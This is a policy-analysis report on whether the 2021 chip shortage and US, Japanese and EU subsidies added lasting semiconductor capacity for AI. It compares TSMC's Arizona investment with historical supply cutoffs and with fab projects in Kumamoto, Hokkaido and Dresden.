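Verhoogen said in Columbia SIPA's *Faculty Spotlight* that "companies aren't simply getting money to do something they would've done anyway". The employment study supports this claim for hiring, unless the shortage explains its results. The claim is harder to assess for fabs, because a subsidy can change whether a company builds one, where it builds it, or only when it builds it.

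A direct test would be to follow the projects that failed to get grants. By the deadline in June 2024, the Commerce Department had received 92 full applications for its main program, and by January 2025 it had made 19 awards. If most of the unsuccessful applicants built anyway, the grants probably made little difference. Nobody appears to have published such a study. It would also miss the effect of the tax credit, which a company can claim without winning a grant.

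TSMC is the most important case for AI. Its $6.6 billion grant is only 2.5% of its planned $265 billion investment, too little to explain the commitment. By the end of 2024, when its first fab was already running, the company had received only $1.5 billion, according to TrendForce. A federal loan of up to $5 billion is worth less than its face value because TSMC has to repay it.

The investment tax credit is a more plausible motive. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the $265 billion will qualify, since the last fabs will probably start construction after the deadline at the end of 2026. If half of it qualified at the 35% rate, the credit would be worth about $46 billion, seven times the grant, and the two together would pay for a fifth of the plan. On an individual fab, the credit may more than cover the extra cost of building in America.

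That is enough to decide where a fab goes, but it is weaker evidence of how many fabs TSMC builds in total. The company also promised its first $100 billion addition in March 2025, four months before Congress raised the credit, so the higher rate can have influenced that promise only if TSMC expected the increase.

### Demand, tariffs and a trade deal

TSMC's plan grew in five steps, under different pressures:

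| Date | Added | Total | Likely influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | $12 billion | Talks with US officials, hope of future support |
| December 2022 | $28 billion | $40 billion | CHIPS Act |
| By April 2024 | $25 billion | $65 billion | CHIPS Act, growing AI demand |
| March 2025 | $100 billion | $165 billion | AI demand, tariff threats, tax credit |
| July 2026 | $100 billion | $265 billion | AI demand, trade deal, larger tax credit |

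Three-quarters of the money came in the last two steps, when TSMC's grant did not increase. Demand for AI chips, which had already led TSMC to bring forward its second Arizona fab, is the strongest explanation for the size of these additions. But demand does not explain the location, because TSMC could have built the same capacity in Taiwan for less. Something else must explain the choice of Arizona, such as subsidies, customers who want a source outside Taiwan, or pressure from Washington.

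The tariff threats that TechSpot reported were real pressure, and they fit the timing of the March 2025 promise. A tariff on imported chips would raise the price of Taiwanese wafers for American buyers, so even an expensive fab in Arizona could become the cheaper option. Lutnick presented the rise from $65 billion to $165 billion as the result of a successful renegotiation, according to TrendForce.

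The U.S. Department of Commerce likewise credits the latest $100 billion to the January 2026 trade deal. It says that Taiwanese companies will invest $250 billion directly and that another $250 billion of Taiwanese investment will bring over other parts of the supply chain. The department did not say how much of this TSMC had already promised.

Lutnick wanted credit for the deal. C.C. Wei cited customer demand, but he had to reassure shareholders that TSMC was not building to please a government. Without TSMC's internal plans, outsiders cannot separate the government's influence from that of customer demand, but it is fairly clear that neither depended much on the 2021 car-chip shortage.

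The influences would also affect world supply differently. Strong demand leads companies to build more fabs, while a tariff mainly changes where they build them and may reduce the total by making chips more expensive. If a blockade led Washington to rely on tariffs instead of subsidies, American capacity could rise a great deal while world capacity hardly changed.

### How much goes back to 2021

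A rough estimate of the shortage's contribution needs three assumptions: how much of the CHIPS Act was due to the shortage, how much of what TSMC added to its plan in 2022–2024 was due to the act, and how much of what it has added since was due to the act. The first $12 billion came before the shortage, so none of it is attributed to the shortage. The percentages below are judgments, chosen to be as far apart as the evidence reasonably allows.

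| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the act's effect due to the shortage | 20% | 60% |
| Share of the $53 billion added in 2022–2024 due to the act | 25% | 100% |
| Share of the $200 billion added since then due to the act | 5% | 50% |
| Investment due to the act | $23 billion | $153 billion |
| Investment due to the shortage | $5 billion | $92 billion |
| Share of the $265 billion | 2% | 35% |

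The low case assumes that Congress would probably have funded the program soon because of China, since it had backed the program by 96 votes to 4 in 2020. It also assumes that TSMC would have expanded in Phoenix, where it already had a site, to serve its customers. In the high case, the program might well have stayed unfunded without the car plant closures, and TSMC would then have stopped at one fab. The high case also assumes that half of TSMC's later expansion depended on the tax credit and on the workforce trained at the earlier fabs. Values near the middle (40%, 60% and 20%) give about 11%.

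The shortage matters more for the fabs that will open first. Under the same assumptions, it accounts for between 4% and 49% of the $65 billion that TSMC had promised by 2024 for the three fabs due by about 2029. The estimate is based on promised investment rather than finished fabs. It also leaves out any direct effect on TSMC's customers, some of whom may have wanted an American supplier after the 2021 shortage.

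These figures all concern investment in the United States. In the low case, the subsidies might add nothing to world capacity, if every extra Arizona fab replaced one elsewhere. If half of the $92 billion in the high case were a true addition to world investment, that would be $46 billion, or $4.6 billion a year over ten years. Dan Kim puts the chip industry's investment at about $150 billion a year when the CHIPS program began, so the increase would be about 3%.

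## Historical supply cutoffs and the industries they left behind

The CHIPS Act is too recent to show whether an industry that grew in a crisis lasts once normal supply returns, but older cutoffs provide clearer evidence. French cotton spinning and American synthetic rubber both grew when war cut off imports, and both survived after peace returned. The record is worse for American synthetic fuels, for the rare-earth mine that reopened in California after 2010 and for the companies that began making masks in 2020.

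### French cotton and Napoleon's blockade

Britain mechanized cotton spinning in the late eighteenth century, and France fell behind. In 1790 France had about 900 spinning jennies, early machines that spun several threads at once, while Britain had about 18,000. French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn did in London. Napoleon lacked the navy to blockade Britain's ports, so from 1806 he tried to shut British goods out of Europe by closing the continent's ports to them.

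*Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2015) uses smuggling around the blockade as a natural experiment. French troops guarded their own coast well, but smugglers brought British cotton in through other countries. In the north, they had to go through Helgoland, a small island in the North Sea, or Gothenburg in Sweden, and then carry the goods overland to France's eastern border. In the south, the British navy controlled the Mediterranean, and Spain opened to British trade after it rose against French rule in 1808. British yarn therefore became much harder to get in northern France, but only somewhat harder in the south. Geography and the war decided which regions got the most protection, whereas governments usually choose which industries to protect, often because they expect them to succeed.

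Juhász reconstructed the trade routes from a shipping newspaper and counted each kilometer by sea as 0.15 kilometers by land, because sea transport was so much cheaper. On this measure, the average French department (an administrative district) went from 379 kilometers from London to 1,055. The main equation compares 88 departments in 1803 and 1812:

S_it = α_i + δ_t + γ ln D_it + ε_it

S is the number of spindles per thousand inhabitants in department i in year t, and D is the effective distance to London. The term α removes permanent differences between departments, δ removes changes that affected all departments equally, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The estimate of γ was about 33. At that estimate, a department at the 75th percentile of added distance gained more spindles per head than one at the 25th percentile, and the difference was about equal to the average department's spindles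 per head in 1812.

The number of spindles in the empire rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million over those nine years. Most of the growth was near the English Channel, while modern mills near the Spanish border went bankrupt. Wool and leather, which France traded less with Britain, showed no similar pattern. The state did little to help cotton spinners. Napoleon disliked depending on imported cotton, taxed it heavily and offered a million francs for a machine to spin flax.

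The northern mills kept their lead after the war ended. For each extra spindle a department had gained from protection by 1812, it had two or three extra in 1840 and five or six in 1887. A jenny wore out in about ten years, so mill owners must have replaced their machines many times. The owner of the subsidized fab in the earlier example gave up when it came time to replace the machines.

The wider benefit faded sooner. Departments that gained spindles through the blockade had higher industrial value added per person (roughly, the value of industrial output minus the cost of materials) in 1860. For 1896, Juhász could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. The published version, Juhász (2018), likewise found a gain that lasted into the second half of the nineteenth century but no later.

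None of this measures how much France as a whole gained. The term δ removes every change that affected the whole country, including the rising price of raw cotton, which hurt all French spinners, and any spread of machinery that would have happened in peacetime. If a spinner set up near Lille instead of Lyon, the gap between north and south widened while the French total stayed the same. The studies of American chip jobs have the same problem when a fab moves from Tainan to Phoenix.

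France also put tariffs on British cotton goods after the wars, so the mills may have survived without matching British prices. Juhász therefore looked at exports too. France was a net importer of cotton goods before the wars and a net exporter by the end of the blockade. In 1828 cotton goods made up 7.5% of its exports. As late as 1850, France and Belgium, both of which had been inside the blockade, had more cotton spinning than other continental countries. A real national gain therefore seems likely, but these figures don't measure how many mills Britain failed to build because it had lost customers, which would have to be subtracted to get the effect on the world.

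### Britain without American cotton

Fifty years later Britain lost its own main supplier of raw cotton. In 1860 the United States provided 77% of Britain's supply and India 17%. When the Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports. British cotton output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or worked short hours.

Indian cotton was the only large alternative, and it was hard to use. Its seeds were small and clung to the fiber, traders added dirt and salt water to make it heavier, and American gins (machines that remove the seeds) cut its fibers. Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, asked whether the shortage led inventors to work on these problems. He sorted British patents from 1855 to 1876 into 22 types of machine for preparing and spinning cotton. Three types dealt with the main difficulties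 of Indian cotton: gins, machines that open and beat the raw cotton, and carding machines that remove dirt. He compared these with the other 19.

Patents for the three types roughly tripled during the war relative to the others. The rise began in the first year and peaked in 1863. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker, had produced no gins just before the war, then went through four designs in about four years. The new machines seem to have reduced waste. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted 22% of the Indian cotton they used in 1862 and about 16% to 18% by 1866–68.

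Prices provide further evidence. A material's relative price normally falls when it becomes more plentiful compared with its rival. India's share of British cotton imports rose to 74% in 1862, and Indian cotton at first got cheaper relative to American. But its relative price began to recover that October and was back at its prewar level by 1863, although Indian cotton was still far more plentiful than before. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton had also become more abundant relative to American cotton, but in quantities too small to interest inventors, and their relative prices mostly stayed low. The most likely explanation is that the new machines had made Indian cotton more valuable to the mills, though Hanlon notes that machine makers' growing experience with Indian cotton could have produced a similar result.

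The British government hardly intervened. Expectations probably mattered more, because many people thought the American South would grow less cotton without slavery. In 1862 The Economist suggested that the loss could last "for some time to come and perhaps for ever". An inventor who expected American cotton back within a year would have had much less reason to design a new gin.

Cotton stayed expensive until the war ended, so invention eased the shortage but didn't end it. Britain's total cotton imports then recovered almost at once, and by the late 1870s India's share was back to its prewar level. But *Temporary Shocks and Persistent Effects in Urban Economies* (Hanlon, 2017) found that although the shortage slowed the growth of cotton towns only temporarily, it left them permanently smaller than they would otherwise have been. An earlier version, *Temporary Shocks and Persistent Effects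 in the Urban System*, traced the loss for at least 35 years.

The closest equivalent in AI would be software that gets more out of older or less popular chips. It could come quickly and without subsidies, since AI companies would have strong reasons to write it. But it would make better use of existing hardware, while the argument that a crisis adds AI capacity is about having more hardware.

### Synthetic rubber

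American synthetic rubber is the best precedent for that argument. By April 1942 Japan had taken almost all the plantations of Southeast Asia, which had supplied 97% of America's natural rubber. Most of the rubber went into tires, which armies needed for their vehicles.

The U.S. government had little ready, although it had been warned. Standard Oil of New Jersey began discussing a synthetic rubber program with the military in 1939, according to *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (Field, 2025). By November 1940 there was a plan to produce 100,000 tons a year, but Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's main lending agency, canceled it three months later because he did not want to spend public money on "expensive plants" without an emergency. After Pearl Harbor, the government raised the target to 400,000 tons in January 1942, 600,000 in March and 800,000 in April.

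The factories made Buna S, a German invention that combines the chemicals styrene and butadiene. American companies already made styrene, but nobody made butadiene commercially, and it became the bottleneck. Jones's earlier compromise had included four small plants to combine the two chemicals but none to make butadiene. A processor fab without memory or packaging would have much the same problem.

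Standard Oil wanted to make butadiene from petroleum. Making it from grain alcohol cost about four times as much but required simpler equipment. The first large alcohol plant opened in February 1943, about 14 months after Pearl Harbor. By June 1944, alcohol plants had produced three-quarters of all American butadiene. Field doubts that the Normandy landings could have gone ahead that month without them.

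The output and cost figures below come from Streb's *Can Politicians Speed Up Long-Term Technological Change?*, which compares the American program with Germany's.

| Year | US output of Buna S (metric tons) | Cost per pound |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 231 | n/a |
| 1942 | 3,781 | n/a |
| 1943 | 185,175 | 35.5 cents |
| 1944 | 680,992 | 30.7 cents |
| 1945 | 730,914 | 23.1 cents |
| 1948 | n/a | 13.6 cents |

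Nearly all of the fall in cost came from replacing alcohol with oil as the source of butadiene, not from learning by doing. Streb calculates that if all the butadiene had come from oil from the start, the cost would have been about 14 cents in 1943 and almost the same in 1948. The companies had little reason to cut costs because the government reimbursed them in full, and little reason to invent because it made them share their patents. By contrast, a chip company that receives a 35% tax credit still pays most of its own costs and keeps most of what it saves.

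The companies would not risk their own money on Buna S, so the government paid for the plants, leased them to the operators for a dollar a year and bought what they made. Construction cost about $700 million and operation about $2 million a day. According to Field, building the plants and running them for two years cost more than $2 billion, while buying and storing the same amount of natural rubber before the war would have cost about $780 million.

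That is a strong argument for stockpiling as insurance, but a stockpile would not have left an industry behind. Stockpiling would also work less well for AI. Natural rubber keeps for three to five years in a warehouse and is still as useful as any other rubber at the end. An accelerator of that age may still work, but newer ones will do far more computing for the same electricity.

By 1948 synthetic rubber cost less to make than natural rubber had cost before the war, when it sold for up to 20 cents a pound. The government kept the plants until a decade or so after the cutoff began, then sold them. Time reported that buyers had taken the six largest of the 27 plants and that contracts were ready for 20 more. Only one small plant attracted no bid. The 27 plants had cost $500 million, but their book value had fallen to $160 million.

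The new synthetic rubber factories kept running after supply from Asia resumed, so the world could make more rubber than it could from plantations alone. This lasting increase in total capacity is the outcome that matters most for AI. The war may mainly have made it happen sooner. American companies had been working on synthetic rubber since the 1920s, and Standard Oil wanted to enter the business anyway.

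### Synthetic fuels

Arab oil producers stopped shipments to the United States from October 1973 to March 1974, and the Iranian revolution of 1979 drove prices up again. During the energy crisis of that decade, officials looked to the rubber program for guidance. *The U.S. government synthetic rubber program, 1941-1955* (Samuelson, 1976), a paper for the federal energy research agency, examined the program for lessons about new energy technologies.

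In June 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support plants that would make oil and gas from coal and shale. The law set production targets equivalent to 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and two million by 1992. It provided about $20 billion at first and allowed up to $88 billion in total.

The price of oil fell from more than $30 a barrel in 1981 to less than $15 for a time in 1986. Exxon abandoned its Colony oil shale project in Colorado in May 1982, and about 2,000 people lost their jobs. Congress closed the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1986, with most of its money unspent and production far below the target.

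Two large plants did open, and they failed in different ways. Union Oil's shale plant at Parachute Creek, Colorado, had a federal price guarantee that protected it from low oil prices. But the plant had constant technical problems and never sustained its planned output of 10,000 barrels a day, and Union Oil closed it in 1991.

The Great Plains plant in North Dakota, which makes gas from coal, worked well but lost money. It cost about $2 billion, including $1.5 billion in government-guaranteed loans. It opened in 1984, and its owners defaulted the next year as energy prices fell. The government took it over and in 1988 sold it for $85 million to a local power cooperative, which was still running it decades later. The cooperative had paid so little that it could make a profit where the original investors could not. This is the same hysteresis as in the fab example, with taxpayers bearing most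 of the loss. A fab that went bankrupt after a blockade might also keep making chips under a new owner, but its bankruptcy would give investors little reason to build another.

### Masks

The United States imported most of its medical masks before COVID-19, many of them from China, and ran short in early 2020. Making masks is far simpler than making chips or butadiene. Existing manufacturers added production lines within months, and dozens of small companies entered the business. In April 2020, the Defense Department awarded $133 million to 3M, Honeywell and Owens & Minor to make more N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that filter fine particles.

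Prestige Ameritech, a Texas mask maker, expanded during the 2009 swine flu outbreak and almost went bankrupt when hospitals returned to cheaper imports. In January 2020 its co-owner, Michael Bowen, told federal officials that he still had four unused N95 lines and could restart them with government help, but they did not take up the offer.

By 2021 imports had recovered, vaccines had reduced demand, and hospitals were again buying mostly on price. Many of the new manufacturers closed or laid off most of their workers. Honeywell opened N95 factories in Rhode Island and Arizona and ended production at both within about two years.

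In November 2021, Congress required three federal departments to buy American-made protective equipment on contracts of at least two years. That helped the remaining companies, but those departments buy only a small part of what American hospitals use, and much of the new industry had already lost its customers by the time the law passed.

### Rare earths in 2010

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which are used in the strong magnets in electric motors, hard drives and missiles. China produced more than 90% of them in 2010. That July it cut its export quotas, bringing the year's total to about 40% below the 2009 level. In September, after a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese patrol ships near disputed islands, shipments to Japan stopped for about two months. By mid-2011, the prices of some rare earths had risen at least tenfold.

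Molycorp owned the Mountain Pass mine in California, once the world's largest source of rare earths, where mining had stopped in 2002. The company went public in July 2010 and spent more than $1 billion on a new processing complex. Prices were already falling when the complex began operating in 2012. Manufacturers had found ways to use less, smugglers were taking rare earths out of China, and new supply was on its way. Molycorp also struggled to get its new equipment to work properly.

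China ended the quotas in January 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. Molycorp filed for bankruptcy that June with debts of $1.7 billion. It had received no price guarantee or large subsidy from the US government.

Lynas, an Australian company, survived the same fall in prices. In 2011 a Japanese state agency and the trading company Sojitz had arranged $250 million in financing for it in return for a long-term supply of rare earths. When Lynas could not keep to the repayment schedule, they gave it more time and lowered the interest, because securing the supply mattered more to Japan than being repaid on time. Lynas became the largest rare earth producer outside China.

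Investors bought Mountain Pass out of bankruptcy in 2017 for about $20 million. Their company, MP Materials, restarted the mine but at first sent its product to China for processing because the United States could not do that step. Similarly, the AI processors made at the Phoenix fab have to go abroad for packaging.

### Rare earths again, 2025–2026

In April 2025, soon after Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Car companies ran short within weeks, and in May Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week. China announced wider controls in October, then in November suspended them for a year as part of a trade truce.

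This time Washington did much more. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which would make it the largest shareholder, with about 15%. It guaranteed the company $110 a kilogram for ten years for neodymium-praseodymium, the main material for magnets, when the market price was around $60. If the price stayed there, the guarantee would cost taxpayers about $50 million for every thousand tons. The department also promised buyers for everything a new magnet factory, due to open in 2028, makes in its first ten years. In January 2026 the government proposed putting CHIPS Act money into USA Rare Earth in exchange for shares.

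These terms address what went wrong at Molycorp, because MP Materials will still get the guaranteed price if China floods the market again. It is too early to know whether the company can do without the guarantee when it ends in the mid-2030s.

China showed in 2010 that it could withhold rare earths, but Washington did not guarantee a price for them until 15 years later, after a second cutoff. The first crisis led mostly to private investment, which was lost when prices fell. After a short blockade of Taiwan, companies could likewise plan new fabs and then drop them once chips are plentiful, and serious public money might come only after a second blockade.

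### The cases side by side

The last column describes each industry about ten years after the cutoff or price shock ended, where that much time has passed.

| Case | Length of cutoff | State spending | Time to first output | Ten years on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French cotton spinning | About 10 years, with leaks | Little | Mills already existed | Growing and exporting, behind tariffs |
| Machines for Indian cotton | 4 years | Almost none | Under a year for the first patents | India still a large supplier to Britain, but losing share |
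| US synthetic rubber | About 3½ years | $700 million for plants, plus $2 million a day | 14 months for the first large butadiene plant | Large industry, passing into private ownership |
| US synthetic fuels | 5 months, then a price shock in 1979–80 | About $20 billion available, mostly unspent | 4 years from the 1980 law | Program closed, one large plant left |
| Molycorp | 2 months for Japan, 4½ years of tighter quotas | No large subsidy | About 2 years | Bankrupt, mine running under a new owner |
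| US masks | About a year | At least $133 million for N95s | Weeks to months | Too early, but many makers closed within 2 years |
| US rare earths since 2025 | Licensing since April 2025 | $400 million in MP Materials shares, plus guarantees | New magnet factory due in 2028 | Too early |

This table can't be used to estimate a success rate because it draws on cases people remember. They remember synthetic rubber because it became an industry and Molycorp because it collapsed in public. They rarely discuss cutoffs after which buyers waited, paid more for a while and built nothing.

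Looking only at successful cases can hide failures, even within the same shortage. Of three wartime attempts to replace scarce rubber, only synthetic rubber became a lasting industry. In March 1942 Congress also approved $45 million to get rubber from guayule, a desert shrub that Dwight Eisenhower, then a young army officer, had recommended subsidizing in 1930. Guayule takes four years to mature, and the government plowed most of the crop under before it yielded much. Planners also expected 120,000 tons of wild rubber from Latin America in 1944 but got 32,800.

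A better test would start from a list drawn up before the outcomes were known. Field mentions a 1940 military report listing 14 strategic materials, including rubber, tin, silk, quinine, mica and manila hemp. Following all 14 to 1955 would show how often a wartime shortage left lasting new capacity. Until someone does this, the cases are more useful for understanding why industries survive than for estimating how often they do.

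### What the survivors had, and whether AI chips have it

Demand was growing in the two clearest successes, French cotton spinning and American synthetic rubber. France went from about a million spindles within its postwar borders in 1812 to three million in 1840, and Americans used more rubber in 1945 than in 1941. Mask makers, by contrast, lost much of their market as the pandemic eased. Growing demand was not enough to save Molycorp, which went bankrupt even as the world needed more rare-earth magnets every year.

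AI chips do well on this test. In 2026 buyers wanted more accelerators than the industry could make, and a blockade of a year or two would leave many orders unfilled. But the blockade could also cause a deep recession, or AI companies could run out of money while waiting for chips. New fabs might then open into a much smaller market than their builders had planned for.

The second test is whether the industry can compete on cost after normal trade resumes. Synthetic rubber passed once its makers switched to oil, while synthetic fuels and American masks failed. AI chips are somewhere in between. The tax credit covers the cost gap between a fab in Arizona and one in Taiwan under the lower estimates of the Arizona cost, but not under the highest. A new American memory industry would also have to compete with established South Korean rivals that might never have stopped production.

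The effect of returning supply also depends on who controls it. Chinese companies had no interest in keeping Molycorp in business. TSMC owns fabs in both Taiwan and Arizona, so it would not want to undercut its own American plants. But it could still slow its next expansion in one place because it had built in the other, and Intel and Samsung would have to compete with its fabs in both places.

The third test is whether an industry had a guaranteed buyer. The government bought the wartime rubber, and Japanese lenders kept supporting Lynas, while Molycorp and most of the new mask makers had to sell at market prices. French cotton is a partial exception, because tariffs protected the mills' market without guaranteeing them buyers. Parachute Creek shows that a guarantee cannot rescue a plant that does not work. That risk is lower for leading-edge fabs if TSMC builds them, because it would be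 copying a process that already runs in Taiwan.

AI chips have rich potential buyers, but a ten-year guarantee like the one for MP Materials would be harder to write because, unlike neodymium, an accelerator designed in 2026 will be long out of date by 2035. The buyer would have to commit to a fab's capacity instead of a particular chip, and would probably have to help pay for new equipment as each process aged. A government could do that, as could a few of the largest AI companies. They would be most willing to sign while chips were scarce, but if the fab took four years to build, they would have to keep paying long after Taiwan's chips were back on sale.

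## Comparison of countries: Japan, the European Union and China

The shortage of 2021 closed car plants in Germany, Japan and the United States, and all of their governments then subsidized fabs, with very different results. TSMC opened a subsidized fab in Japan in early 2024, while the largest project under the European Union's Chips Act will not be fully running until 2028. The shock was similar everywhere, so most of the difference must come from how governments spent the money and which companies took it.

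Every large economy ran short of chips in 2021, so there is no unaffected country from which to estimate what governments would have spent without the shortage. None of them lost its supply of AI accelerators in that shortage, but China lost at least part of its supply when the United States restricted exports in October 2022. China is therefore the closest current example of a cutoff in AI chips.

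### Kumamoto

Japanese companies' share of the world's chip sales fell from 50.3% in 1988 to 10% in 2019 (吳, 2026, *日本Rapidus獲政府2.3兆日圓力挺 挑戰2奈米晶片盼重振半導體榮光*). The government already wanted to reverse this decline before the chip shortage made cars scarce. In July 2020 the Yomiuri newspaper reported that the government hoped to attract TSMC. The shortage made the case easier to argue, much as it did in Washington.

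TSMC announced a fab in Kumamoto, Japan, in October 2021. Sony and later the car-parts maker Denso took stakes in it. Japan's parliament approved money for chip plants that December, and the government promised the fab up to 476 billion yen, nearly half its cost. The fab opened on February 24, 2024, according to DIGITIMES's *Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing, Inc. (JASM)* (2026), and began volume production that December, about three years after the announcement. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about four and a half years to get that far, though its chips are harder to make.

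The Kumamoto fab makes chips for cars and image sensors, the kind that ran out in 2021. Demand for them has since been weaker than expected. TSMC originally planned to make 55,000 wafers a month there, on processes from 12 to 28 nanometers. It now plans to make 45,000 and will drop the 12- and 16-nanometer chips, the most advanced of the group.

The plan for a second fab next door has changed more. TSMC originally planned to make 48,000 wafers a month there, mostly of 6- to 12-nanometer chips. In February 2026 it changed the plan to 3-nanometer chips because of AI demand, and in October the industry ministry approved the change, as Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026) reports. The first phase will make only 6,000 wafers a month, starting in December 2028.

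Together the two fabs will therefore produce about 51,000 wafers a month at first, half of the 103,000 originally planned. The change still benefits AI, because the original plan included no capacity for leading accelerators. By the same arithmetic as for Phoenix, 6,000 wafers a month are enough for about two million large accelerators a year, before subtracting defective chips.

Kumamoto gives some support to the idea that a chip shortage can help AI later. A program that began with car chips left TSMC with a site, trained staff and a willing government, all of which helped it move to AI when the market changed. But AI demand prompted the change of plan. The second fab's final size will also depend on how much the government now pays, according to Newtalk. Japan had set aside 732 billion yen for the original design.

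Japan is also gaining the capacity to make some of the other parts of an accelerator. TSMC is expanding its advanced packaging work in the country, according to *TSMC expands Japan footprint with 3nm fab, advanced packaging push* (Wang, 2026). The government has promised Micron up to about 500 billion yen for its Hiroshima site, where the company plans to make high-bandwidth memory from around 2028. If both projects stay on schedule, Japan could be making all the main parts of an accelerator domestically before the United States does.

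The local effects resemble those in Arizona. Chip output on Kyushu has risen by about 60% during TSMC's expansion, but local companies have won only a small part of the new spending (Wang, 2026, *Kyushu chip output jumps 60% amid TSMC expansion*). A second site also brings its own risks. An earthquake disrupted the Kumamoto fab in the summer of 2026, although it was back to normal by early August (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake*).

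### Rapidus

Japan's other large project is much riskier. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and NTT, founded the foundry Rapidus in 2022. It is developing a 2-nanometer process with IBM at a new fab in Chitose, Hokkaido, and plans to start volume production between October 2027 and March 2028. No Japanese company had made logic chips anywhere near that advanced.

Nearly all of Rapidus's money comes from the Japanese state. By June 2026 the government had provided 2.6 trillion yen, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). About 2.35 trillion of that was research aid, and the other 250 billion was spent on shares. Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026) puts the company's total capital at 425 billion yen, which leaves about 175 billion from private investors, or roughly a fifteenth of what the state has provided.

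Japan's industry ministry plans to invest another 400 billion yen in Rapidus by fiscal 2029, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026). Rapidus also hopes to list on the stock market around 2031 and to borrow about 2 trillion yen from banks, which want to see more share capital first, according to 권's *日정부, 라피더스에 2029년까지 2.1조원 추가 출자 검토* (2026).

Rapidus has begun trial operation, but its yields and customers are still in doubt. 凤凰网's *日本斥资1000亿，豪赌2nm* (2026), a Chinese version of a Reuters report, quotes an executive at a possible customer that already buys from TSMC, who worries that a company that left TSMC could not go back if Rapidus failed. An analyst at the research firm Omdia is more hopeful, because TSMC serves small customers last and some cannot get capacity at all. In October 2026 Rapidus announced that 17 companies would help its customers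 design chips, which is useful but is not the same as having orders.

Rapidus probably would not exist without the subsidy, so additionality is less of a problem here than with TSMC in Arizona. The greater doubt is whether the fab will work. A government that funds a project private investors have rejected can be sure its money made a difference, but the investors may have had good reasons to reject it. One Japanese official told Reuters that nobody would know for ten years whether the project had succeeded.

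Even if Rapidus succeeds, its success would owe little to the car-chip shortage, because car makers did not need 2-nanometer chips in 2021. Japan's leaders have been more concerned about the loss of a once-dominant industry and about what China might do to Taiwan.

### Europe's 20% target

In March 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, set a 2030 goal for Europe to make at least 20%, by value, of the world's "cutting-edge and sustainable semiconductors". The Council of the European Union repeated that wording in 2025. Meeting the goal would roughly double Europe's share. Because the Commission expected the world market to double too, European output would have to quadruple.

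The chip shortage was part of the reason for the European Chips Act. German car output in 2021 was 34% lower than in 2019, and the evaluation in the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) gives both the pandemic's disruption and other countries' subsidies as the act's origins. The Commission proposed the act in February 2022, and it took effect in September 2023, after the worst of the shortage had passed.

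*The EU's strategy for microchips* (European Court of Auditors, 2025) counts €86 billion of expected funding for 2021 to 2027, of which the EU itself managed about €4.5 billion, or 5%. Half of the total was expected from private companies, so the plan depended on their willingness to build. National governments had to provide most of the rest.

The auditors concluded that the EU was very unlikely to reach 20%. They cited the Commission's own forecast of July 2024, which had Europe's share of revenue across the whole chip business rising from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030. The newer forecast is worse:

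| EU share of world revenue | 2023 | 2030 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chip business, from design software to packaging | 11.7% | 11.6% |
| Chip companies | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| Foundries | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Chipmaking equipment | 27.9% | 33.5% |

The European Commission nonetheless expects Europe's fabs to go from 1.07 million wafers a month in 2023 to 1.39 million in 2030, an increase of 30%. World capacity should grow just as fast, leaving Europe's share at 8.1%. The extra 320,000 wafers a month matter more than the flat share for judging whether a shock adds capacity. The Commission attributes the increase partly to the pandemic shortages, which encouraged chipmakers to expand, and partly to unusually generous state aid. It expects growth to slow to between 1% and 3% a year after 2030 if policy does not change, so the boost looks temporary.

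Few of those wafers will add to AI capacity. By the end of 2025 the Commission had approved aid for eleven projects worth about €32 billion, none of which will make leading-edge processors. The projects include plants for power chips in Sicily and for car and industrial chips in Dresden, and an advanced packaging plant in Novara, Italy.

In March 2022 Intel announced two fabs in Magdeburg, Germany, which were to cost about €30 billion, nearly as much as the eleven approved projects together. The German government promised almost €10 billion. Intel postponed the fabs in 2024 as its losses grew, and canceled them in July 2025 along with a packaging plant in Poland. EUbusiness reports that the auditors had warned that one cancellation could hurt the whole sector, because European chip funding goes to a few big projects. Wolfspeed also gave up its plan for a power-chip fab in the Saarland.

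The EU's program has therefore remained more focused on the 2021 shortage than America's has. Although its target was for cutting-edge chips, its money has gone mostly to the kinds that cars and factories use. The plants making these chips may well protect car makers in the next shortage, but they will add almost nothing to AI capacity.

### The same fab in two places

TSMC is building a fab in Dresden with three European partners, Bosch, Infineon and NXP. It is similar enough to TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto for a fairly direct comparison.

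| | Kumamoto, first fab | Dresden |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | October 2021 | August 2023 |
| Start of production | December 2024 | Late 2027 (planned) |
| Original range of processes | 12 to 28 nm | 12 to 28 nm |
| Planned wafers a month | 55,000, later 45,000 | 40,000 |
| Government's share of the cost | Nearly half | About half |

TSMC took a little over three years to get from announcement to production in Japan and expects to take more than four in Germany. The two governments are paying about the same share of the cost, so the level of subsidy does not explain the gap. Part of the explanation is that Germany needed more approvals. Japan's government could settle the terms with TSMC and get the money from its own parliament two months after the announcement. Germany also needed the European Commission's consent, because EU law limits state aid, and got it in August 2024, a year after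 the announcement.

The European Chips Act told national authorities to handle fab permits as quickly as their laws allowed, but it set no time limits, and the Commission admits that this has not sped up permits much. At TSMC's site in Kumamoto, Japan, construction crews worked around the clock. Urgency probably mattered too, since car makers were desperate for chips when TSMC committed to Kumamoto but could mostly get them by the time it committed to Dresden, Germany.

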